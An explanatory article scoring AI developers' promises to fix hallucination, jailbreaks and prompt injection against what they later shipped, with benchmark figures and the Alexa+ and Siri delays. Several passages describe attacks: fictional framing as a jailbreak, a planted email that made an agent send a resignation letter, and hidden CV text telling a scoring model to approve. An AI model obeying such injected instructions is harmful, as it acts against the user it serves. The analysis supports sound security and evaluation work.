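# The track record of promises to fix AI vulnerabilities before wider deployment

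## What was promised, and how to score it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, developers have connected these models to search engines, then to email accounts and web browsers, and lately to means of payment. The models have had known flaws throughout, which developers have discussed publicly. Some executives forecast when a flaw would be gone. Some companies tied a product's wider release to fixing a flaw, and others announced fixes or admitted that they had no solution. Comparing those statements with what the companies then shipped gives some idea of how far to trust a developer's forecasts about the safety of its own products.

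### Three flaws, and why access matters

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues describe asking a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday. It gave three different dates, all wrong, and also got the title of his doctoral dissertation wrong, though nobody was attacking the system. They attribute these errors largely to how developers test models, since a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

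A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. A common method is to present the request as fiction. A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a request for a scene in a novel that includes a deceptive phone call about where to vote. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well outside the novel. If the model had included the script, the fictional framing would have been a jailbreak. A jailbreak is called universal if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests and narrow if it works on only a few.

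Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, to make the system act against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an inbox in which one email contains invisible instructions to forward the last month's internal messages to an outside address. The user is the victim of this attack, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

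The harm from an attack depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that can only answer will at worst produce a bad summary, but an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as clicking, sending or buying, may forward the user's messages. Hallucinations also do more harm in agents. An invented account number is a nuisance in a chat window, but an agent with a bank card can lose a payment by using it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test attack on the agent in the company's own Atlas browser. An automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

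The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing one of the three helps, but may not be enough. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a conference talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel pointed to attacks that work with only two.

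### One stream of text

Developers tell models to ignore instructions in emails, which helps but cannot fully solve the problem. The reason is clearest from a comparison with an older attack, SQL injection, which David C makes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web form, such as the name field, and a carelessly written site runs it. Programmers can completely prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that it can never run the text.

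A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the incoming email all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole. David C calls such a system "inherently confusable" and gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may comply because nothing in it sets the CV apart as material to be judged. Developers can train a model to give priority to real instructions, mark outside content as data, or filter for suspicious phrases, but an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways.

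There is some dispute over whether this makes a full cure impossible or only very hard. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible if the model represents instructions and data in the same numerical space and nothing enforces a boundary between them. Other designs may avoid this condition. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the representation of every data token, so that a word has one form as an instruction and another as data. Their models separated the two much better and resisted more injections in tests, without dedicated safety training or a loss of performance. This improvement is still far from the guarantee a parameterised query gives. A developer who promised to eliminate prompt injection from the usual kind of model was therefore promising something nobody knew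 how to do, though a promise to reduce it was reasonable. Hallucination is different because a model can always decline to answer, and OpenAI denies for this reason that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Four kinds of statement

A dated forecast gives a time by which a flaw will be fixed or much reduced. The best known is from 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that it would take "a year and a half, two years" to get hallucination to a much better place.

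A release condition delays a product's first or wider release until a flaw has been reduced. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing an extension that lets Claude operate the Chrome browser. It opened the test to 1,000 paying users and wrote that "some vulnerabilities remain to be fixed" before general availability. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the company's aim of getting attack rates "much closer to zero" first.

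A fix claim is a statement that a known flaw has already been repaired. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that a version of the Atlas agent trained against newly discovered attacks "has already been rolled out to all ChatGPT Atlas users". The claim covered only the attacks OpenAI had found, and other fix claims should be read with the same limit in mind. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

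A disclaimer is an admission, made at release, that a flaw remains unsolved. In its post announcing the Atlas update, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem" in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, which also opened the Chrome extension to all Max plan subscribers.

Scoring any of these requires knowing what the developer had to achieve, by when, who measured it, and what shipped. The deadline for a release condition is the day of the wider release. The deadline for a fix claim has already passed, and scoring it means checking whether the attack, or a close variant, still works.

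A promise is scored "kept" if its target was definite and evidence from outside the company shows that the target was met. It is "kept on the developer's own measure" if the only evidence is the company's own tests. It is "missed" if the date passed, or the product was released, with the target unmet. Many statements are too vague to score. "Much closer to zero", for example, gives no number, so fair-minded people could disagree about whether 2% meets it. A disclaimer is not a promise and gets no verdict, but it does count as evidence of foresight, because a company that warned of a flaw that then persisted had judged its product correctly.

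Whether a promise counts as kept can depend on the measure. OpenAI compared a small version of GPT-5 with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions, compared with 75% for o4-mini. But it also gave slightly fewer right answers, 22% compared with 24%, because it declined to answer half the time. The newer model would therefore meet a promise of "fewer hallucinations" but not one of "more accurate answers."

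### Attack success rate

The usual measure for jailbreaks and prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that succeed. The rate depends on which attacks are chosen. In July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) relayed a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, against an attacker allowed fifteen attempts per scenario. By September, Anthropic was reporting 4.8% for the same model on the same benchmark, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. The most likely reason for the increase is that the new set of attacks was harder.

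A person, or more often another language model, must also judge which attempts succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two systems both fail half the time. A judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly still puts their failure rates at 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each.

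Then there is the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99^100). Comparing a one-attempt rate with a many-attempt rate is therefore meaningless, though researchers have done it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but its own method had 392 attempts at each question and the rival had one. A method with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

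The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. Published rates for several Claude models show that real attempts don't fit this assumption. The Opus 4.5 rates come from Anthropic's system card for that model and from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The one-attempt rates are rounded, so the formula's results are approximate.

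| Model | Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula gives | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Hidden instructions, mixed tasks | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Opus 5 | Hidden instructions, mixed tasks | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Adaptive attacker, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10% | Anthropic |

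The formula overestimates the attack success rate every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts. One likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard targets. For example, if attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the others, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100. Adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence, have the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises p over successive attempts.

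Outside the laboratory, the number of attempts, n, is hard to define. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot rehearse against the exact system they plan to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. It also points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. Those thousand attempts are not independent, because an email that works on one agent will probably work on most agents of the same make. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one breach but makes any breach that does occur much larger.

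### Is 99% good enough?

Willison (2025) has argued since 2022 that a defence which works 99% of the time is not good enough. People often reply that no security fix is perfect, but he points out that parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and that correcting a mistake restores full protection. If the defence against SQL injection were only 99% effective, he argues, nothing that relies on a database would be safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he calls even 95% "very much a failing grade" for web security. The arithmetic above supports his view in one respect. An attacker can choose which attacks to try and keep the one that works, so a success rate averaged over many attacks is a poor guide to how well the best one works.

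The reply is that people manage risks they cannot remove. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which no one expects to eliminate. Schneier thinks it is impossible to prevent in general, but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. David C wants to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, mainly through ordinary software limits on what the model can do. An agent reading email from strangers should have no more privileges than a stranger would. He suggests that if the remaining risk is still intolerable, the job may not suit a language model.

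Some evidence favours the managers. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and extract a secret from it. Some 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If those attempts were independent and typical, the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), Willison granted that the developers' training appears to make attacks much harder. He would still not deploy an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through.

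By then the two positions had moved fairly close on what to build, since both involved limiting what a hijacked agent can do. They still differed on how much to leave to the user. Anthropic's Chrome extension asked the user by default before it bought or published anything, and Willison, in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), doubted that ordinary users would make good decisions about such risks. The wording of a promise determines which standard to score it by. A developer who said a flaw would be solved has to meet Willison's standard, while one who said it would be reduced has to show the reduction. Anthropic itself wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

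### Which promises people remember

Explicit promises to solve a flaw before granting access are rarer than people often suppose. Anthropic's condition for its Chrome extension comes close, but it covered only "some vulnerabilities" and set no figure. Companies have also widened access while conceding in the same announcement that the problem was unsolved, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5. A company that does this may be acting unwisely, but it has not broken a promise.

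Remembered quotations are also a biased sample. For years, people keep repeating confident forecasts that failed, but they forget cautious forecasts and those that came true. A company's private decisions about holding a product back may never have been quoted. A tally of famous promises kept and broken therefore cannot show how often AI developers keep their promises in general.

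## Forecasts that hallucination would be gone by 2025

Several of the best-remembered forecasts are about hallucination, and most of those date from 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Altman expected a large improvement, while others expected the problem to almost disappear, though people tend to quote these forecasts together.

### The forecasts

In June 2023, Altman took questions at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi. Ganesh Bagler, a professor there who had spent years trying to get AI systems to invent South Asian recipes, told him that hallucinations might be acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in a recipe. Altman replied that OpenAI would get hallucination to "a much, much better place", which he thought would take "a year and a half, two years. Something like that", and that "at that point we won't still talk about these". His estimate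 fell between December 2024 and June 2025. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*, called the answer optimism, "if not an outright commitment".

Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, went further the same month, posting on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied "Bet?" The scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had heard nothing back. Gordon Crovitz recounts the exchange in *AI gets accurate*, including a later post in which Marcus told readers to look at the fine print. According to Marcus, Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to allow a model that still got things wrong 20% of the time. Marcus had offered to bet against Suleyman, so his account of the definition warrants some caution.

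Crovitz forecast that 2024 would be the year models began to stop making things up. He argued that AI companies have every incentive to fix the problem because they earn money by licensing their models to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy answers. He also had a stake in the matter as co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft.

Marcus told the news agency AFP in May 2025 that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had bet him "any amount of money" in 2023 that hallucinations would go away in three months. Marcus said he offered $100,000 and Hoffman would not take the bet. This forecast is the boldest but also the least well documented, since The Jakarta Post's *Generative AI too flawed to be transformative* (2025) gives only Marcus's account.

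In April 2024, Raza Habib, chief executive of the London start-up Humanloop, said on a panel at a Fortune conference that he was optimistic hallucination could be solved. When pressed for a date, he answered "Within a year." He argued that after the first stage of training, a model's confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right surprisingly well, but that training on people's preferences then spoils the match. Habib thought developers only had to find a way to preserve what the model had already learned. He also thought the products could be useful without a solution, since people already cope with search engines that return links instead of an answer.

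Suleyman became more cautious that year, after moving to Microsoft to run its AI business. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI* reports on a podcast in which he put models at 80% accuracy and said users would need 99% to keep trusting them. He said this would take two more generations of models, to what he described as GPT-6 level, with up to 100 times the computing power and perhaps another two years. This forecast differed from his 2023 one because it was about agents, which have to produce exactly the right command for another program. But an invented detail makes a command fail, so it would be odd to expect hallucination to be largely gone by 2025 and commands to become reliable only in 2026.

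### The sceptics

O'Brien also spoke to people who doubted these forecasts. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said "This isn't fixable." In her view, a language model only ever selects a plausible next word, so its text is correct only by chance. She added that developers might tune models to be right more often, but the remaining errors would probably be about obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them.

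Not all developers shared the optimism of 2023. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which was selling a chatbot at the time, said that models are designed to predict the next word and that "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately."

### The first half of 2025

The public was optimistic too. In June 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), invited forecasts on whether OpenAI would cut hallucinations fivefold from GPT-4's launch version by 30 June 2025. This set a definite target for a claim similar to Altman's. The combined forecast was still 80% in December 2024, but it had fallen to 10% by the end, and the question resolved No.

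The year in Habib's forecast ended in April 2025, the month OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. On one of OpenAI's own tests, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, twice as often as the older o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. o3 made more claims in total, including more true ones and more false ones. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why.

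Connecting models to a search engine worked better. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-4o with search answered 90% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly, and that GPT-5 with search later reached 95.1%. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions contain errors, so scores on that test could rise little further.

GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, about five weeks after the Metaculus deadline. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on three tests of long factual answers, shows a rate of about 1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and about 5% for o3. This is the fivefold drop forecasters had been waiting for, but measured from o3 instead of GPT-4. The models did worse without web access. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven OpenAI models on FActScore, one of the three tests.

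A test that did use GPT-4 as a baseline showed a much smaller gain. The test, run by the company Vectara, measures how often a model adds unsupported material when it summarises a document. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives Vectara's rates as 1.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for GPT-5. The task was already easy in 2023, so there was little room for improvement.

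None of the forecasters had made wider access conditional on their forecast coming true, and access grew anyway. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and place orders in a web browser, though it handed control back to the user for payment details. By the end of the year the agent in Atlas could send email from a user's account, and Anthropic had opened its Chrome extension to every Max subscriber. Amazon, by contrast, said that hallucinations had to be "close to zero" before it released its new Alexa.

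### Why models guess

On 5 September 2025, a little over two years after the Delhi meeting, OpenAI wrote that hallucination remained "stubbornly hard to fully solve". According to the paper it published that week, hallucinations begin as ordinary classification errors. If a model cannot tell a true statement from a plausible false one, it will sometimes write the false one. Hallucinations persist because tests reward guessing, as the example of Kalai's birthday showed. OpenAI compares the model to a student facing a hard exam question.

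A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. The average value of a guess is then

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). When a wrong answer costs one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. When it costs three points, the model should be more than 75% sure.

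This supports part of Habib's argument, since OpenAI also traced part of the problem to how developers reward models, which they can change. But good calibration would not have been enough, because a model that is rightly 60% sure of its answers will still get 40% of them wrong if it is rewarded for giving them all. Crovitz had expected paying customers to push developers toward accuracy, but developers were competing on tests that gave credit for lucky guesses.

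### The end of 2025

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tried to change the incentive with *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and selected them for difficulty. Models have no search engine and are told that it is better to decline than to answer wrongly. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in particular units. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong.

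The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses a penalty of k = 1. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. It got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61%, or about 49% of the whole test. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower rate, 26%, even though it got only 16% of the questions right. It got about 22% wrong and declined most of the rest.

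Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon afterwards with a score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's 39%, or about 53%, and it must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly.

Those questions tested a model working from memory, while HalluHard more closely resembles how people use chatbots. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second model, playing the user, then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge extracted individual claims, fetched the full text of the sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. For coding, the judge looked for invented packages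 and functions.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, hallucinated at a rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 with reasoning were 54% and 38%. Web search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 30% of Opus 4.5's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's. In one example from the benchmark, a response cites a real paper on SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

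Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because the questions got narrower.

HalluHard's rates can include true claims that the cited source does not support. The judge also makes mistakes. Its decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of human checkers 88% of the time, while two human checkers agreed with each other about 93% of the time. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a rate of 30% or more.

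The results support Bender's more specific prediction. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about ones they had made up. Models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items and to hallucinate about the real ones, probably because their training data contained traces of the real items, enough to prompt a guess. Readers will also usually miss a false detail with a genuine citation unless they open the source.

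GPT-5 shows how far one model's results can vary with the test.

| What GPT-5 had to do | Help available | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write long answers on well-documented topics | Web search | About 1% hallucination | OpenAI |
| Summarise a document | The document itself | 1.4% hallucination | TechRadar |
| Answer short factual questions | Web search | 95.1% correct | Fan and colleagues |
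| Give cited answers over three turns, or write code | None | 65% hallucination | Fan and colleagues |
| Answer hard short questions or decline | None | 49% of all questions wrong, an 81% hallucination rate | Jackson and colleagues |

The top and bottom rows are both accurate, but in 2025 an executive could have quoted the top one as proof that hallucination was nearly gone, and a critic could have quoted the bottom one as proof that nothing had changed. The easy tests supply the answer or cover topics that many web pages describe. The hard tests cover topics that few pages describe, and the model has to rely on memory. The gap is wider still because the denominator for the 81% excludes everything that GPT-5 got right.

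### Late 2026

Models improved faster in the year after the forecasts' deadline. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. The company then removed questions that had become too easy and released a new version of the benchmark, on which most models scored lower. By December 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the best overall score was 67, for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score a year earlier, on the easier version, was 13.

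Different models lead on the two measures. Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, so its score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong. That is 12 out of the 21 it failed to answer correctly, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon got at least 45% right, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of the questions. If Carbon's accuracy was exactly 45%, it is the better choice only when a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers may well be that harmful when the questions are about drug doses, though probably not in a pub quiz.

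A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model can get one by declining most of the questions it would have got wrong. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a rate of 8% and ranks just behind two Gemini models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader kind of unreliability. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total, the average for the same five models fell to 86%.

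Scores fall when a model must answer correctly every time because each try is another chance to fail, as with repeated attacks. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 95.6% on a single try. If every answer independently had that chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers in a row would be 0.956^16, or about 49%. Carbon managed 80.5% because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got right only some of the time. The second kind is a problem for an unattended agent, because a successful trial run does not show that the next run will succeed.

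Visual mistakes such as miscounting objects, which are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense, made up 73% of these errors. In another 8%, the model gave the standard answer to a familiar puzzle whose details the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. The questions also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some model had already answered incorrectly. People made mistakes too. Individual human testers got 91% of the exam's original questions right, and when the researchers tried out a question about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

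### Invented cases in court

Court filings offer a rough measure of the harm. Since 2023, lawyers have been submitting briefs that cite cases a chatbot made up. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 instances in US courts by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

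The count rose eightfold in a year, although benchmarks suggest that models improved. More lawyers were using chatbots, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to check citations. People may also check less when models are right more often. The count shows that harm can grow while the error rate falls, if use grows faster. It leaves out invented citations that nobody caught.

Courts have begun to hold developers responsible as well. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich found Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, not as search results from elsewhere.

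### How each forecast did

Altman's "much, much better place" is too vague to score strictly because he gave no number. By mid-2025 it fairly described products that could search the web for short factual answers, but not the models alone, since o3 had just scored worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own test and the fivefold improvement on Metaculus had not happened. By late 2026 it fits the models as well, so Altman was right about the direction and too early on the date. He was wrong that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations, since OpenAI itself published a paper on them ten weeks after his later date.

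Suleyman's 2023 forecast was also wrong, whether "by 2025" meant the start of the year or its end. The best models of November and December 2025 still failed a third or more of HalluHard's checks in some configurations with search. The forecast was wrong on AA-Omniscience even with the 20% allowance that Marcus described, since the leading model was wrong about twice that often. Fable 5.2 would have met the allowance, but it came a year late.

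Habib was also wrong, going by the plain meaning of "solve". His remark that the products could be useful without a solution has held up much better, judging by how many people went on to use them. If Marcus remembers the conversation correctly, Hoffman's forecast had failed by the spring of 2024 at the latest. Without Hoffman's own words, the forecast should not count for or against anyone's record.

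Among the sceptics, Amodei was right that some rate of error would remain. Bender's claim that the problem cannot be fixed is still unresolved, though the drop to a 4% hallucination rate shows that developers can greatly reduce hallucination by getting models to decline to answer.

Suleyman's 2024 estimate was the most careful of the set. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a little over two years after he spoke, so he was close on the date. It is less clear whether a model of that generation is reliable enough to act. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8% of the time on a single try and 83.4% when it had to get all 16 answers right. The November version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 97.8% and 92.4%. Both models fall short of 99%. The questions were chosen to expose weaknesses, and they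 did not involve the commands to other programs that Suleyman had in mind. OpenAI is also cautious about its own alignment tests, writing in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

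## The delayed launches of Alexa+ and the new Siri

Amazon and Apple both set out to rebuild Alexa and Siri, which people already used every day, around language models. Both companies missed their own launch dates, holding the new versions back because the assistants didn't work well enough.

### Amazon's condition

Amazon demonstrated a generative version of Alexa in September 2023. The company planned to release it in October 2024, then postponed the launch until 2025, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AI lead says technical issues are holding back Alexa AI*. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad*, mentions a Fortune report from about that time on leaked documents that identified critical flaws in the new assistant.

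In January 2025 Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence and had been Alexa's chief architect, told the Financial Times that "hallucinations have to be close to zero". He said this was "still an open problem in the industry" and did not give a figure for "close to zero". The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI*, which carries the interview, lists hallucination, response speed and reliability as hurdles Alexa had to clear before the roll-out.

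Amazon had good reason to set a high standard for reliability. The original Alexa answered questions by searching a defined set of facts, so it could fail to find an answer but had little opportunity to make one up. It also used hundreds of outside services, which received billions of requests a week, according to Prasad. At one billion requests a week, an error rate of 0.1% would mean a million mistakes, including wrong orders and lights that stay off. A former senior member of the Alexa team said that at Amazon's scale, invented answers could occur many times a day and damage the brand.

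Several former employees blamed the delay mainly on the difficulty of joining Alexa's older, predictable software to language models. Amazon had to write programs to translate between the two without losing the consistency customers were used to. A current employee said the problem was getting Alexa to work reliably, "close to 100 per cent of the time".

Anthropic's Claude models were to power part of the new Alexa. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a similar condition for releasing agents in general. He said in 2024 that people had to be able to trust them, and "once we get to that point, then we'll release these systems".

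### What Amazon shipped

Amazon (2025) announced Alexa+ on 26 February 2025, the month after Prasad's interview. The preview began in March for people who joined a waitlist or bought a newer device, according to ChatAI's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ Nationwide in the U.S. With $19.99 Monthly Pricing* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported that tens of millions of people joined the preview before the general US release, which TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) dates to 4 February 2026. By July, Alexa+ was also open to everyone in Canada and in early access in eight other countries.

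Alexa+ can order groceries and takeaway food, reserve a table, book a ride and buy almost anything sold online. It has the customer's address and preferred payment method. Users can also forward emails to it, such as those from a child's school, and have it add the dates to a calendar. These emails could contain prompt injections.

In Amazon's most ambitious example, a customer needs an oven repaired. Alexa+ goes to the website Thumbtack, finds a repairer, logs in, arranges the visit and reports back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". If Alexa+ invented a detail at any step, it could make a wrong booking before the customer saw the error.

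Amazon gave no error rate in either announcement. It did report that customers interacted with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old version, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who have to repeat a request also interact more.

Martin Thalberg had used Alexa for years to run lights, timers and shopping lists, but in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), he describes switching Alexa+ off after a week. He complains that Amazon spoiled what had worked well by making Alexa cleverer. *Amazon Alexa won't stop saying 'lalala' and users are creeped out* (McNeal, 2026) relays reports of Alexa repeating "la" for several minutes. One review and reports of one bug are not enough to establish a failure rate for an assistant with tens of millions of users.

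### Did Amazon meet its condition?

On a generous reading of Prasad's words, Alexa+ might have brought hallucination close to zero. Most requests to a household assistant are for things like music, timers and the weather, which a model connected to the right service can handle with little risk of hallucination. Averaged over billions of requests, the rate could be close to zero even if Alexa+ got unusual questions wrong as often as other language models of early 2025 did. It is unclear from Prasad's words whether he meant the average across all requests or the rate on difficult ones.

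But nobody outside Amazon can check either version without a figure. The company had models for detecting hallucinations, so it may well have measured them, and it did not announce that it was dropping the condition. The fairest verdict is that the condition was too vague to score and that Amazon launched without offering evidence of having met it. Amazon had a second chance to publish a figure at the general release a year later. Prasad had already left the company at the end of 2025, Goldman reports.

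### What Apple promised

Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, on 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. It included a version of Siri that could search a user's messages and email and take actions in apps. Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) quotes two of Apple's examples. A user could ask Siri when their mother's flight would land, or ask it to play a podcast a friend had recommended, even if they didn't remember whether the recommendation came by text or email.

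John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, explains why the flight question is hard. Siri has to find the flight in the user's messages, work out that the question is about this trip and not one from 2019, and look up the current arrival time. If it got each step right 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would answer correctly 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time, which is too low for someone relying on the answer to decide when to drive to the airport.

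On 7 March 2025, Apple told reporters that the new Siri features would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". A week later, Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, had told an internal meeting that the delay was due to quality. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, the technology worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time at best. Walker said that competitors might have launched the features "in this state or worse".

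According to MacRumors' *Apple Reassures Siri Team Members Feeling Disappointed and Embarrassed* (2025), he also gave a more ordinary reason for not hurrying: Apple had commitments to other projects, which might now be more urgent than the postponed features.

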